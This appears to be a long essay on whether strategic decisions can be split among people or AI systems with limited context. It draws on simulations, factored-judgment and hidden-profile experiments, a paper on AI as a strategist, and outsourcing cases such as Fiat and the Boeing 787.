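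The last arrangement is hard to split. Nine of the choices are easy to settle alone, but the other three depend on nearly everything, and a change anywhere can upset them. A yearly budget is probably like this, since it has to reconcile every department's plans. So is a delivery schedule that draws on sales, stock, staffing and transport. An organisation can split off the work that feeds into such a decision, but whoever makes the decision still has to consider all of that work together.

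### What separate departments find

In *Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006), simulated companies each made eight choices. An integrated company considered one change at a time and accepted it only if it helped the whole company. A split company gave four choices to each of two managers, who accepted any change that helped their own four.

When every choice affected every other, the integrated company did better at first because the split company's two managers kept undoing each other's improvements. In the long run, the split company did better on average. Its managers' one-sided changes sometimes made the company worse for a while, which let it leave poor combinations of choices that the integrated company stayed with. A third company, which was split for the first 50 rounds and then integrated, did best. When no choice affected any other, all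 three companies reached the same result.

Rivkin and Siggelkow compare this with the stockbroker Charles Schwab, which set up a separate online business in 1995. The new unit introduced flat prices and new software, but having two sets of prices and services under one name confused customers. In 1998 Schwab merged the unit back into the company and kept the flat prices. The fund manager Vanguard never set up a separate unit. It already dealt with customers directly and by mail, so the internet required fewer changes. In the simulation, too, integration worked better for companies that started close to the best plan.

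The integrated company in the simulation is very short-sighted, so this result is weaker evidence against keeping decisions together than it appears. Eight yes-or-no choices have only 256 combinations, and a decision maker who could evaluate them all would pick the best. The simulation compares two ways of searching for a good plan without evaluating every combination. It is therefore more relevant to strategies that are too large for anyone to evaluate completely, such as one with 48 choices, which has about 281 trillion combinations.

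A related result suggests a risk in collecting the best answers from separate helpers. In a simulation by Rivkin and Siggelkow, two department heads each sent their two favourite proposals to a chief executive, who chose the best combination for the company. The company did worse when the department heads could examine more options, because they could always find two proposals that suited their own department and never had to send up one that was worse for their department but better for the company. Even a loyal helper would filter out the same proposals if they could measure only one part of the result.

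The same article describes an American industrial computing firm that made its departments cut their lists of innovative projects by a third. New product introductions then rose by 150%. That is a single case, and other things may have changed at the firm.

A chief executive who reviews proposals does not always help either. In an earlier simulation, Rivkin and Siggelkow (*Balancing Search and Stability*) found that such a reviewer helped companies when their choices had few links, placed at random, and hurt them when there were many. The reviewer rejected every change that would hurt at first, including those that might have led to better results.

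These simulations don't show that real strategic choices interact, because the interactions are built into them. The NK model also makes each interaction unusually disruptive. When one choice changes, the model redraws at random the contributions of all the choices that depend on it, as if replacing an oven could turn a bakery's best loaf into its worst. Rivkin and Siggelkow acknowledge that this assumption is extreme.

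### How strong the links are in real companies

Researchers have mapped which activities affect which others in several well-known companies, and Rivkin and Siggelkow counted the links. IKEA's map has 20 activities and Southwest Airlines' has 18, and in both, each activity is affected by an average of 3.4 others. Across ten such maps, the average ranges from 2.2 to 3.5, far lower than it would be if every activity affected every other.

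In Vanguard's maps, the number of activities grew from 18 to 48 between 1974 and 1997, while the average number of links into each grew only from 2.2 to 3.0. A few activities were also much more central than the rest, so Vanguard's links looked more like the arrangement that favours a small core. These patterns suggest that people in a growing company don't need to know about many more of its activities to do their own part well, which would make the work easier to split. But the maps record only whether a link exists, not how much money depends on it, and the scholars who drew them had to decide what counted as a link.

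The strength of links is easier to measure in factories. In 1990 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that modern manufacturing practices, such as flexible machines, small batches and frequent product changes, are complements. Two practices are complements when adopting one increases the gain from adopting the other:

*f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) > *f*(1, 0) − *f*(0, 0)

Here *f* is profit, and each practice is marked 1 if the company has adopted it and 0 if it hasn't. At the furniture company, going premium raises profit by $11 million if the company produces in small batches, but lowers it by $6 million if the company keeps the large line. A manager who tried complementary practices one at a time could easily conclude that none of them works.

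In a 1997 study, Casey Ichniowski, Kathryn Shaw and Giovanna Prennushi tested whether the effects of personnel practices depend on one another. They compared 36 steel finishing lines at 17 companies that all did the same job. Lines with a full set of newer practices, including incentive pay, teamwork, flexible jobs, training and job security, ran for about seven percentage points more of their scheduled time than lines with traditional practices. Adopting a single practice had little or no effect.

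Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran reported a similar pattern in 2021 from a survey of more than 30,000 American factories. Those that used software to make predictions from their data had up to $918,000 more in sales than comparable factories. The gain appeared only in factories that also had educated workers, production designed for continuous flow, or substantial investment in information technology. Sharon Novak and Scott Stern found that carmakers' decisions about which parts to make themselves also depend on one another.

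Better-run factories may adopt more good practices of every kind, which would make the practices look more complementary than they are. The steel study partly avoids this problem because it also includes data on production lines that changed their practices. Its results are good evidence that some interactions are strong enough to make choosing practices one at a time fail.

They are weaker evidence that someone must see the whole picture every time. Once a company knows that five personnel practices work together, head office can send the list to every plant, and no plant manager has to rediscover why. The hard part is finding the combination the first time. Choices such as which business to enter or which rival to buy are harder to study this way because few companies make the same choices under similar conditions.

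### An AI as the strategist

Gans (2025) extended Van den Steen's theory in *AI as Strategist* to ask what would change if an AI system chose the core. In the model, a strategist can create value by making a better decision than the responsible manager would, or by getting several managers' decisions to fit together. A strategist can do one without the other. For example, a strategist who knows less about shop layouts than the manager in charge can still help a retail chain by noticing that the layout should suit the chain's chosen market.

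Making decisions fit also depends on authority. A strategist without it can only advise, and managers follow the advice some of the time. Gans draws on later work by Van den Steen, which found that a strategy works better when it comes from the chief executive than from an outsider, because people expect the chief executive to carry it out. At the furniture company, if a consultant recommends premium furniture and the production department sees only a 30% chance that it will happen, production keeps the large line. A chief executive who controls the product range can remove that doubt. So, apart from questions of blame, one reason to give a single person the right to decide is that other people can then plan around the decision.

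Gans concludes that an AI strategist would need the least formal authority where data are plentiful, because managers could see for themselves that its advice was good. The paper recommends different arrangements for different decisions:

| Kind of decision | Recommended arrangement |
|---|---|
| Plenty of data, such as managing stock | The AI advises, and people keep formal control so that someone is accountable |
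| Some data, but disputed, such as choosing production technology | The AI decides, with human oversight |
| Little data and much judgment, such as entering a new market | A person decides, with advice from the AI |

These recommendations assume that AI is better with data and people are better with ambiguity. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment and says the contrast extrapolates from "known stereotypes between machines and people". The model has only three decisions, and every manager already knows how their own decision has to fit with the others. It therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI system could discover such dependencies in a real company.

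One of its suggestions doesn't depend on the stereotypes. A human chief executive cannot explain a strategy to every manager in person, so the explanation passes through layers of management and changes on the way. An AI strategist could talk to every manager at once. The head of production could ask it what "premium" means for batch size instead of guessing from a one-line announcement.

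## Whether the needed context can be written down and passed on

The furniture company's production department needed only the announcement "we are going premium" because it already knew everything else that affected its choice. Two choices that depend heavily on each other can still go to different people if a short message tells each person what they need to know about the other's part. The second point of dispute is how often people can write such messages and whether the recipients use them.

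A message can fail because the sender doesn't know what the receiver will need, because it is too short to hold what matters, or because the receiver has the information and doesn't use it. A longer message fixes only the second problem. All three failures have occurred in experiments, mostly on small tasks with a known right answer.

### Judging a film review from short quotes

In 2020 Ought tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell whether its conclusion was true. The arguments were about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, using quotes and smaller claims. A second expert picked quotes from the review to undermine each step.

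The judges never saw the review, which might run to 5,000 characters. They usually had about 200 characters of quotes in favour and 200 against. At least four people judged each step, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its argument passed.

| Version | What each judge saw | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | The claim | 55% |
| One step | The claim, with quotes for and against | 65% |
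| Two levels | Either one smaller claim with its quotes, or the main claim with its smaller claims and some opposing quotes | 69% |

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the pass mark for each version after seeing the results. In the two-level version, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Someone who called every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. The difference between the one-step and two-level versions was too small to show that the extra level helped.

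With a different pass mark, nine false claims got through. One was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as an insult to adults in their twenties. Elsewhere the review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate, but the second expert could not fit enough of these clues into a short quote. If *S* is the claim, *q* the quote and *t* the whole review, the problem is that

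P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

In some of these cases another hundred characters would have been enough. In others the clues were scattered across the whole review.

More room would not have helped with another false claim, that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited about the politics. The reviewer actually wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotes, and no quote can show that something is missing. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine false claims that passed.

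A busy executive could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the bakery owner reads in a report that hotels buy a lot of dough, that they like local suppliers and that guests praise the bakery's bread. All three points may be true even if no hotel wants frozen dough.

Twelve true claims failed, six of them partly because the evidence was indirect. For example, one paragraph of a review made it clear that the critic liked the film, though no single sentence did. This resembles Barnard's feeling for the whole, but it is small enough that anyone can check it by reading the paragraph. The experts' mistakes in building the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve failures, so splitting does not fully explain them.

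### Ten-minute turns on a maths problem

Some of the same researchers had tried another kind of splitting in late 2018. Volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each volunteer had ten minutes and then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. A volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

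This is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because the volunteers spent only 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes, or about seven turns, per problem. Many problems therefore ran out of players in less time than a lone programmer might have needed. The organisers thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least for beginners, but they did not compare the two carefully.

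One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, the notes were so long that reading them used up the whole turn. The same player got furthest when someone had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Players couldn't pass on the job of fixing a mistake they hadn't noticed. On one problem, 41 players took turns working on code with a single wrong line, and none of them fixed it. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that. Better notes would have helped players get started, but no earlier player could have told them where the mistake was.

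Crowd work, in which many strangers do small paid tasks online, has worked better for some kinds of product. In 2016 Nathan Hahn and colleagues described the Knowledge Accelerator, a system that built long answers to practical questions, such as how to get more tomatoes from a plant. Workers found web pages, cut out useful passages, sorted them into topics and wrote them up, and nobody supervised the whole article. Raters generally scored the articles higher than leading web pages on the same questions.

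In 2017, Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed six crowd teams that were developing web applications. Each team had a workflow, a fixed plan of who would do what and in which order. The plans helped people coordinate but often kept them from changing course when they learned something new.

The two findings are compatible. Advice on watering tomatoes is useful even if its author hasn't read the advice on pruning, but a web page that needs customer names from a database is useless if the database doesn't store them. The Knowledge Accelerator also had a plan that suited any how-to question, so its designers could improve the plan from one article to the next. The parts of a strategy usually have to work together, like those of the web applications, and the people working on it learn things along the way that change what the parts should be.

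### Facts that never come up

In both the film test and the relay, people had little room or time. Psychologists have found that groups also fail to pass on facts when they can talk to each other. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Stasser and Titus had written 16 facts about each candidate and had other people rate the facts beforehand, so they knew candidate A was the strongest.

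Stasser and Titus let everyone in some groups read all the facts. In other groups, they divided the facts so that A looked weak to each member, although the group together still had every fact. The numbers count positive, neutral and negative facts, in that order.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 8, 4, 4 | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| What each member of a divided group read | 2, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 1 | 1, 8, 1 |

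All four members read the same four negative facts about A, but each read a different pair of the eight positive ones. The experiment then went as follows:

1. Each student read the descriptions and privately named a favourite.
2. The students handed the descriptions back and wrote down what they remembered.
3. The group discussed the candidates and agreed on one.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best option can be identified only by a group that pools its facts. Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 24% of the 21 groups whose facts were divided as in the table. In a third arrangement, which split the students' first impressions between B and C, 12% of 17 groups chose A. Although the students knew that others in their group might have different facts, the share who preferred A in the groups divided as in the table fell from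 25% before the discussion to 20% after it.

This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Suppose each member mentions any given fact they know with probability *p*. A fact that only one member knows then comes up with probability *p*, while a fact that all *n* members know comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each member mentions 30% of the facts they know (*p* = 0.3), a group of four hears 76% of the facts everyone knows and 30% of the facts only one member knows. On average, they mention 2.4 of A's strengths and 3.0 of A's weaknesses, but 3.0 of B's strengths and 1.2 of B's weaknesses. For A to come out ahead, each member has to mention about two-thirds of what they know. Stasser and Titus expected people also to argue for the candidate they already preferred, which makes it even harder for A to come out ahead.

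The result has held up well. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had them all (summarised in Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes made sure that everyone in a group wanted the same thing and paid them for success. Most groups still chose an inferior option, so conflicting interests can't be the whole explanation.

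Experience doesn't seem to help much either. Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, had 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations do a similar task, choosing a manager in groups. Eight other board members who saw all the facts had each picked the best candidate without difficulty. When the facts were divided among their members, only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision picked that candidate. The groups were fairly confident in their choices, but the more confident groups were no more likely to be right.

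The experimenters arranged the facts so that first impressions would mislead, so these figures don't show how often real boards go wrong. A quick vote is enough when each director's facts support the same choice as the whole file. But a company that divides a decision among specialists can't tell in advance whether their separate facts will do that. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies and found that groups tended to share less information when their members were less alike and when fewer of them could have found the answer alone, which is when they had the most to gain from sharing.

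These experiments give some support to the view that one person should have all the information. The eight board members who saw everything needed no discussion, and in Stasser and Titus's experiment 67% of the students who had read every fact preferred A before anyone spoke. But the complete file contained only 48 short facts in that experiment and 30 in the one with board members. A person can read either file in ten minutes, but can't read everything a company knows about a possible merger that quickly.

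### Facts that arrive after the decision has formed

Even a perfect exchange of facts may not be enough. In *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010), people worked alone, with no group discussion, to choose one of three candidates for a professorship using three lists of facts. Each list alone favoured the wrong candidate, but the three together favoured the right one.

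Sixteen participants read one list, named a favourite and then received the other two lists. Only 25% of them chose the best candidate. Another 18 received all three lists at once and named no early favourite, and 78% of them chose the best candidate. All participants had the same information when they made their final choice. The samples were small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

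Faulmüller and colleagues suggest that people examine a fact more critically, and so find more faults in it, when it contradicts what they already think. This can happen even when they aren't deliberately defending their view. An executive who forms a view from the first memo on Monday and receives the complete file on Thursday may therefore make a worse decision than one who saw nothing until Thursday.

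Real groups that discussed the same three lists did even worse, with one success in 15, though the sample was too small to show that discussion itself did further harm. If people start out favouring the wrong option, sharing every fact solves only part of the problem.

### Conclusions that lose their evidence on the way up

In a company, the person who examines the evidence usually passes on only a conclusion, so the person who decides rarely gets the facts directly. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption, because the doubts stay with the person who saw the evidence. The next person treats the conclusion as a fact and builds on it.

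The helper who told the bakery owner that a fifth of the hotels would switch suppliers might have phoned five hotels, one of which said yes. The owner, who has only the fraction, bases the whole sales estimate on it without knowing that it rests on five phone calls. The helper has also gained some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, since the owner has no easy way to question the estimate.

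Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured something very similar in experiments with more than 5,000 people, reported in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*. Participants listened to short forecasts about house prices or a retailer's revenue and passed each one on in a recorded voice message. Some forecasts predicted a rise and some a fall. Some came from a confident speaker with good sources, others from a hesitant one with poor sources. Other people then heard either the original or the passed-on version and reported what they believed.

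After a forecast was passed on, its direction had about a third less effect on what listeners thought it predicted, and its reliability had about 90% less effect on how reliable they thought it was. After one retelling, listeners changed their own expectations by about the same amount whether or not the original forecast was well founded.

Senders often left out the forecast's reliability because it didn't come to mind while they were speaking, much as Byrnes would expect of knowledge that needs a cue. When Graeber and colleagues asked them afterwards, they remembered how reliable the forecast was and thought this was as important to pass on as the prediction. Message length doesn't explain the omission, since the longest tenth of messages were about as long as the originals and fewer than 30% of those mentioned reliability.

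Graeber and colleagues also cite a review by the research organisation RAND of the 2002 American intelligence estimate on weapons in Iraq. The review found that qualifications disappeared from the executive summary, and that officials treated the conclusions as more definite the higher the draft went. Political pressure may have played a part, but the experiments show that much the same can happen when senders are paid to pass the message on faithfully.

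### What longer summaries and better questions repaired

| Failure | Example | Did more material help? | Did a better question or procedure help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sender left out what mattered | Forecasts without their reliability | Longer messages did not | Yes, a reminder to include it |
| The message was too short | The "high-school" activists | It probably would have in some cases, but nobody tested it | Not tested |
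| The receiver didn't use it | Candidate lists read after naming a favourite | No, the lists were already complete | Yes, reading everything before naming a favourite |

The easiest fix Graeber and colleagues tried was a line on the recording screen telling people to pass on both the prediction and its reliability. With that line, people lost no more of the reliability than of the prediction. Paying them equally for both had worked less well, since they still lost about 70% of the reliability and 30% of the prediction. This fits the view that splitting work takes extra effort, rather than being possible only up to a limit, because one added line closed the gap between the two losses.

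Procedures for group discussion have a weaker record. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups with a structured discussion shared more information (a correlation of 0.41), and that groups that shared more of their members' private facts performed better (0.50). Coffeng and colleagues gave half of their boards a procedure, which was either to assign each member a candidate to represent or to fill in a table of strengths and weaknesses. But only three of these 21 boards chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without a procedure, even though the boards with a procedure felt they had weighed the pros and cons better.

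In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favourite, raised the quality of decisions but also caused more personal conflict. Coffeng and colleagues thought the evidence for this method came from too few groups to support firm conclusions. Moving the discussion online makes little difference by itself. According to *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on medical teams, the 2012 meta-analysis found that groups communicating by computer were about as good at sharing private facts and making decisions as groups meeting in person.

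Written notes may be more promising. In Sharika and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 44 groups they analysed solved a hidden profile, an unusually high share. Their participants made notes while reading and kept them during the discussion, while the Dutch board members had to rely on memory. Both sets of participants knew that one of the candidates was best, but the tasks and the people differed, so the notes may not explain the result.

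Reminders and forms work when their designer knows what people tend to leave out. "How sure are you, and why?" is a useful question about any forecast. A bank that approves thousands of loans can build a good list of such questions from the loans that went bad. If the bakery owner had used a standard form with a line for staff changes to write the accountant's summary, it would probably have included the head baker's plans.

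The owner would have had more trouble passing on a fact that no form covers, such as a rumour that the supermarket is changing its buyer. A general question, such as "What might make this plan fail?", could remind the owner of the rumour, but only if the owner sees its connection to the plan. The accountant could ask about it directly, but would first need a reason to suspect it. For an unusual decision, letting the accountant talk to the owner and read the files may therefore be safer than continuing to improve the summary.

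## What happened when firms contracted out work that needed the whole picture

Outsourcing is the nearest thing to a field test of splitting work among people with limited context, and it lasts much longer than these experiments. The firm that designs a car's brakes, for example, works from the carmaker's specification and may know almost nothing about the seats or the gearbox.

Contracting out is an imperfect test of whether work can be split into context-limited subtasks, because a contractor has different interests as well as less context. A supplier may do poor work because it lacked information or because it had no reason to try harder. Most of the research also concerns engineering rather than strategy.

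### The parts Fiat stopped designing

Until the 1990s Fiat designed its cars almost entirely itself. It then handed suppliers the design of whole systems, including the brakes, the suspension, the dashboard, and the seat belts and airbags. Becker and Zirpoli (2011), in *Beyond product architecture*, followed the change through 77 interviews between 1997 and 2008 with managers and engineers at Fiat, its research centres and its suppliers. At the peak, suppliers did 85% of the engineering design, measured by the value of the vehicle. Fiat kept engine development, most of the assembly and the car's architecture, meaning how the car divides into systems and how those connect. Its managers thought this was the knowledge that mattered, and a reader of *Design Rules* might have advised them to keep it.

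Electronics upset this division of work. Engineers used to design the fuel system, the engine and the exhaust one after another, and a supplier could design the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust, without knowing much about the rest. Then carmakers added sensors that measure the oxygen in the exhaust and software that adjusts the fuel in response. The parts now affected each other continuously, so the converter that performed best on its own was no longer the best one for the car.

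Fiat's project engineers had stopped designing such parts, so they gave suppliers vague and incomplete specifications. The mistakes emerged late, and Fiat then had to negotiate with suppliers over the cost of redesign. "You cannot integrate the performance of components you know very little about," the director responsible for integration told Becker and Zirpoli in 2006. Fiat fixed most of the faults before the cars went on sale, but the expense and delay made it hard for the cars to break even. The case is better evidence that splitting such work adds expense and delay than that it is impossible.

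Fiat still had some of the knowledge. Its research centres employed people who understood the components in depth, but they did not deal with suppliers on each new car, so Fiat made decisions without drawing on what they knew.

Fiat had neither the money nor the time to bring all the design work back in-house. It cut the suppliers' share of design to about half and changed which cars it designed itself. In each market segment, it chose one "template" car and took charge of all the systems that mattered most to buyers in that segment. These included the suspension for sports cars but not for small economical cars. Fiat's engineers worked out, for example, how the bonnet, seats, airbags and belts of a small car affect one another. Outside firms could then develop whole further models from the template, including fitting the systems together.

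Development time on some projects fell from 26 months to 18 or even 15. Some of that reduction came from computer simulation, since Fiat went from 215 prototypes per new car to 24 over ten years. Even so, the template cars are good evidence for the view that most executive work can be split, because Fiat contracted out even the integration once it had done it properly in one car. The arrangement lasts only until the technology changes and someone has to design a new template.

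Fiat's trouble also shows why a well-defined interface between parts may not be enough. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Happens When You Outsource Too Much?*, which describes an unnamed European carmaker with a similar history, distinguishes making parts fit together from making the whole car perform well. A standard mounting ensures that any supplier's seat will bolt to the floor, but deciding whether a quieter seat is worth an extra four kilograms still requires knowing how much weight the engine, the brakes and the fuel target allow.

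### Why firms know more than they make

Aircraft engine makers buy many of the parts in an engine's control system, which regulates the fuel, yet they keep engineers who understand those parts. In *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) explained that they do this because the technologies in an engine advance at different speeds and affect each other in ways that nobody predicted. If a supplier brings out a much faster sensor, for example, the engine maker has to work out whether the fuel pump can respond quickly enough to use it, because neither the sensor maker nor the pump maker knows the other's part.

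Prencipe (2000), in *Breadth and Depth*, likewise argued that engine makers need to understand how the components they buy work inside in order to specify, assess, test and integrate them. Turkina, Van Assche and Mudambi (2025) argue that coordinating suppliers takes a wider range of knowledge as engines have become more complex and interdependent. But a firm might keep such knowledge out of habit or caution, so finding out whether it helps requires comparing customers who know more about what they buy with customers who know less.

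Takeishi (2002), in *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, studied component design that Japanese carmakers had contracted out. Nine suppliers described 45 projects in which they had designed a component for a carmaker. Each supplier reported on several carmakers, and Takeishi compared each project with the same supplier's average, so that a very good supplier could not make all its customers look well informed. The suppliers rated how much the carmaker's engineers knew about 18 matters, some concerning the component itself, such as its technology and cost, and others concerning how it worked with the rest of the car.

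Although suppliers did most of the detailed design, components turned out better when the carmaker's engineers knew more. In ordinary projects, the engineers mainly needed to know how the component fitted the rest of the car, and could leave knowledge of the component itself to the supplier. When the technology was new, they also needed to understand the component, because nobody yet knew what problems it would cause.

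This evidence could be biased, because the same person at the supplier usually judged both the result and the customer's knowledge. Someone pleased with a project may remember the customer as well informed. The suppliers also chose which projects to report.

Takeishi's interviews describe problems that the ratings could not show. An engineer at one carmaker said that designs were very good for a few years after suppliers took over, but then failed to improve as the carmaker's own engineers forgot what they had known. A company that checked the results after two years would have concluded that outsourcing had done no harm. Another carmaker kept the right to approve each component, but a sales manager at a supplier said it could no longer evaluate the newest ones and always adopted them later than its rivals.

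Firms can slow this loss without taking the work back. The best-informed carmaker in Takeishi's study moved its engineers between related components and promoted only those who had moved, except for engineers who had chosen a specialist career. It also wrote down what they learned and ran internal classes. At another carmaker, engineers new to a component relied on suppliers to teach them about it. Toyota used a more expensive method for electronics, which it had always bought from its affiliate Denso. It began to develop some systems itself while continuing to buy others.

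### Better at launch, slower to improve

Novak and Stern (2007), in *How Does Outsourcing Affect Performance Dynamics?*, compared outsourced and in-house work over the life of a car. They divided luxury models from a fifteen-year period into seven systems each, such as the brakes and the engine, and recorded how much of each system the carmaker produced itself. They measured quality by yearly *Consumer Reports* ratings.

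In a model's first year, systems that were more outsourced averaged 3.59, while those made more in-house averaged 3.07. The gap had closed by the fourth year because the in-house systems had improved and the outsourced ones had barely changed. After adjusting for other differences, a fully in-house system gained about 0.45 to 0.92 points more than a fully outsourced one. Neither arrangement was clearly better over the whole life of the model.

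Novak and Stern explain this by what a contract can cover. Before launch, a carmaker can pick the best supplier in the world and write the performance it wants into the contract. After launch, customers complain about problems nobody foresaw. The carmaker can tell its own engineers to fix them, but a supplier may have no obligation to do so and little to gain from it. The same pattern could appear because limited context mattered most when something unexpected happened, or because suppliers saw everything but weren't paid to fix new problems, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

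Simple comparisons of this kind can also mislead because firms don't choose at random what to outsource. A carmaker probably outsources its brakes because it knows an excellent brake supplier, and makes its own engines because it is good at engines. If every firm chose well, outsourced and in-house parts could look equally good even though swapping them would make both much worse. Novak and Stern tried to get round this by using the links between carmakers' choices about different systems. They predicted how much of a model's brakes the firm would make in-house from the circumstances of its other systems, such as whether it already owned the plant for them. The results held up, though less reliably when the comparison stayed within a single company.

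### Costs that appear after the decision

A company that splits up work has to estimate beforehand what the split will cost. *Uncovering the hidden costs of offshoring* (Larsen, Manning and Pedersen, 2013) examines how those estimates go wrong, using Offshoring Research Network data on companies that move services abroad. Companies made more errors when the arrangement was more complex. The complexity of the task itself raised the errors when the work went to an outside firm abroad, while the complexity of the whole arrangement raised them when the work went to the company's own foreign office.

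A supplier's separate interests cannot explain the errors at companies' own offices. In *Failing to estimate*, Larsen gives examples of what companies overlook. Local wages rise faster than expected, and the distant staff need far more explanation and supervision than planned.

Suppose an insurer expects to save $2 million a year in wages by moving its claims department abroad, and budgets $500,000 a year for training and supervision. If training and supervision cost $1.8 million instead, the yearly saving falls from $1.5 million to $200,000. The insurer can still split the work, but it might not have chosen to if it had known the cost.

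Experience and close attention to organisational design when planning the move both reduced the errors. But the economists' advice to keep splitting work while it pays is hardest to follow where the work is most interdependent, because firms estimate the cost least accurately there.

### The Boeing 787

Boeing used to give its suppliers finished designs to build from, a system it called "build-to-print". For the 787 Dreamliner, a long-range airliner, it asked them to design their sections of the aircraft as well. According to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *It's time to rethink Boeing's global manufacturing approach*, the work took place at 135 sites in about two dozen countries. Japanese companies made the wings, and Italian and American ones made large parts of the fuselage. The main partners paid for their own development work, chose many of their own subcontractors and were supposed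 to install wiring and pipes before shipping each section. Boeing planned to join the sections in a few days at its factory near Seattle. MIT Sloan's *Will risk result in reward for Boeing's Dreamliner?* describes Boeing's role as a large-scale systems integrator, which was also how Fiat had seen itself.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2004 | Boeing launches the 787 and plans the first delivery for 2008 |
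| July 2007 | Boeing shows the first aircraft to the public, with many systems missing and temporary fasteners holding it together |
| July 2009 | Boeing agrees to pay $580 million for the South Carolina factory where its partner Vought makes the rear fuselage |
| December 2009 | The 787 flies for the first time, more than two years late |
| September 2011 | An airline receives its first 787, more than three years late |
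| January 2013 | Regulators ground the fleet for about three months after two battery failures |

Sections had arrived in Seattle unfinished, sometimes without the paperwork Boeing's mechanics needed to see what work remained. Boeing wrote off about $2.5 billion on the first three aircraft, which it could not sell. By early 2016 it had more than $28 billion of production costs on its books that it hoped to recover from later aircraft. Not all of that was due to outsourcing, because early copies of any new airliner cost far more than later ones. Jim Albaugh, who then ran Boeing's airliner business, said in 2011 that the company had spent much more on the recovery than it would have cost to keep the key technologies closer to home.

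Kotha and Srikanth (2013), in *Managing a Global Partnership Model*, studied how Boeing regained control of the 787 programme. Boeing placed some of its own staff with its partners, opened a central support centre to track problems across the supply chain, took over some of the suppliers' work, and used its bargaining power to make partners change. Kotha and Srikanth argue that these measures were all meant to let Boeing see what its partners were doing and who knew what. Boeing decided to make the wing itself on its next large airliner, the 777X. But the Japanese partners kept making the 787's wings, and most of the original division of work survived.

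One of the three main explanations for the delays is that Boeing gave up too much of the integration. Its remedies support this. Boeing built a centre to monitor its suppliers, which it would not have needed if it could already see what they were doing. In 2009 it also had to strengthen the join between the wing and the body, where the work of different partners met.

Another explanation is that the contracts gave partners a reason to finish late, even if they knew everything about the aircraft. The partners would recover their development costs only once Boeing delivered aircraft, and Boeing could not deliver any until the slowest partner had finished. Suppose there are 50 partners, and finishing on time would cost one of them an extra $2 million in overtime but bring forward payments worth $10 million, provided the other 49 also finish on time. If each of the 49 independently has a 95%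 chance of finishing on time, the chance that they all do is 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8%. The overtime is then worth about $800,000 on average and costs $2 million, so the partner lets its schedule slip.

The remaining explanation is that the aircraft's design was very new. Carbon-fibre composites made up about half its weight, and electricity did jobs that compressed air had done on earlier airliners. Some of the delay had more ordinary causes, including a worldwide shortage of fasteners and an almost two-month strike by Boeing's own machinists in 2008.

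Boeing changed the materials, the contracts and the division of design work on the same aircraft, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. A comparison with the Airbus A380 helps a little. Airbus also relied heavily on suppliers but kept much tighter control of the design where parts met. The A380 was still more than a year late, largely because Airbus's German and French sites had used different versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit. Even within one company, an employee in Hamburg can know as little about the work in Toulouse as a contractor would.

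Some people objected to the outsourcing plan before anyone knew how it would turn out. L. J. Hart-Smith, an engineer at Boeing, warned colleagues in 2001 that a company which outsources most of an aircraft still has to pay for the planning, supervision and support that make the parts fit, and can end up with the costs while its suppliers take the profits. His warning makes the integration explanation more credible than one thought up afterwards, when the plan is easy to call foolish. But it is only one warning, and large companies receive many about projects that go on to do well.

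### Where design and production came apart cleanly

Contract chip making is the best example on the other side. Nvidia, Apple and many other companies design chips but don't manufacture them. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The largest, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), has done this since 1987. The division works like this:

1. The foundry publishes rules for each of its manufacturing processes, such as how narrow a wire can be and how close it can run to the next. It also supplies mathematical models of how the transistors will behave.
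2. The customer designs a chip, simulates it with these models, and runs software that checks every shape on the chip against the rules.
3. The customer sends the foundry a file, and the foundry makes the chip without needing to know what it is for.

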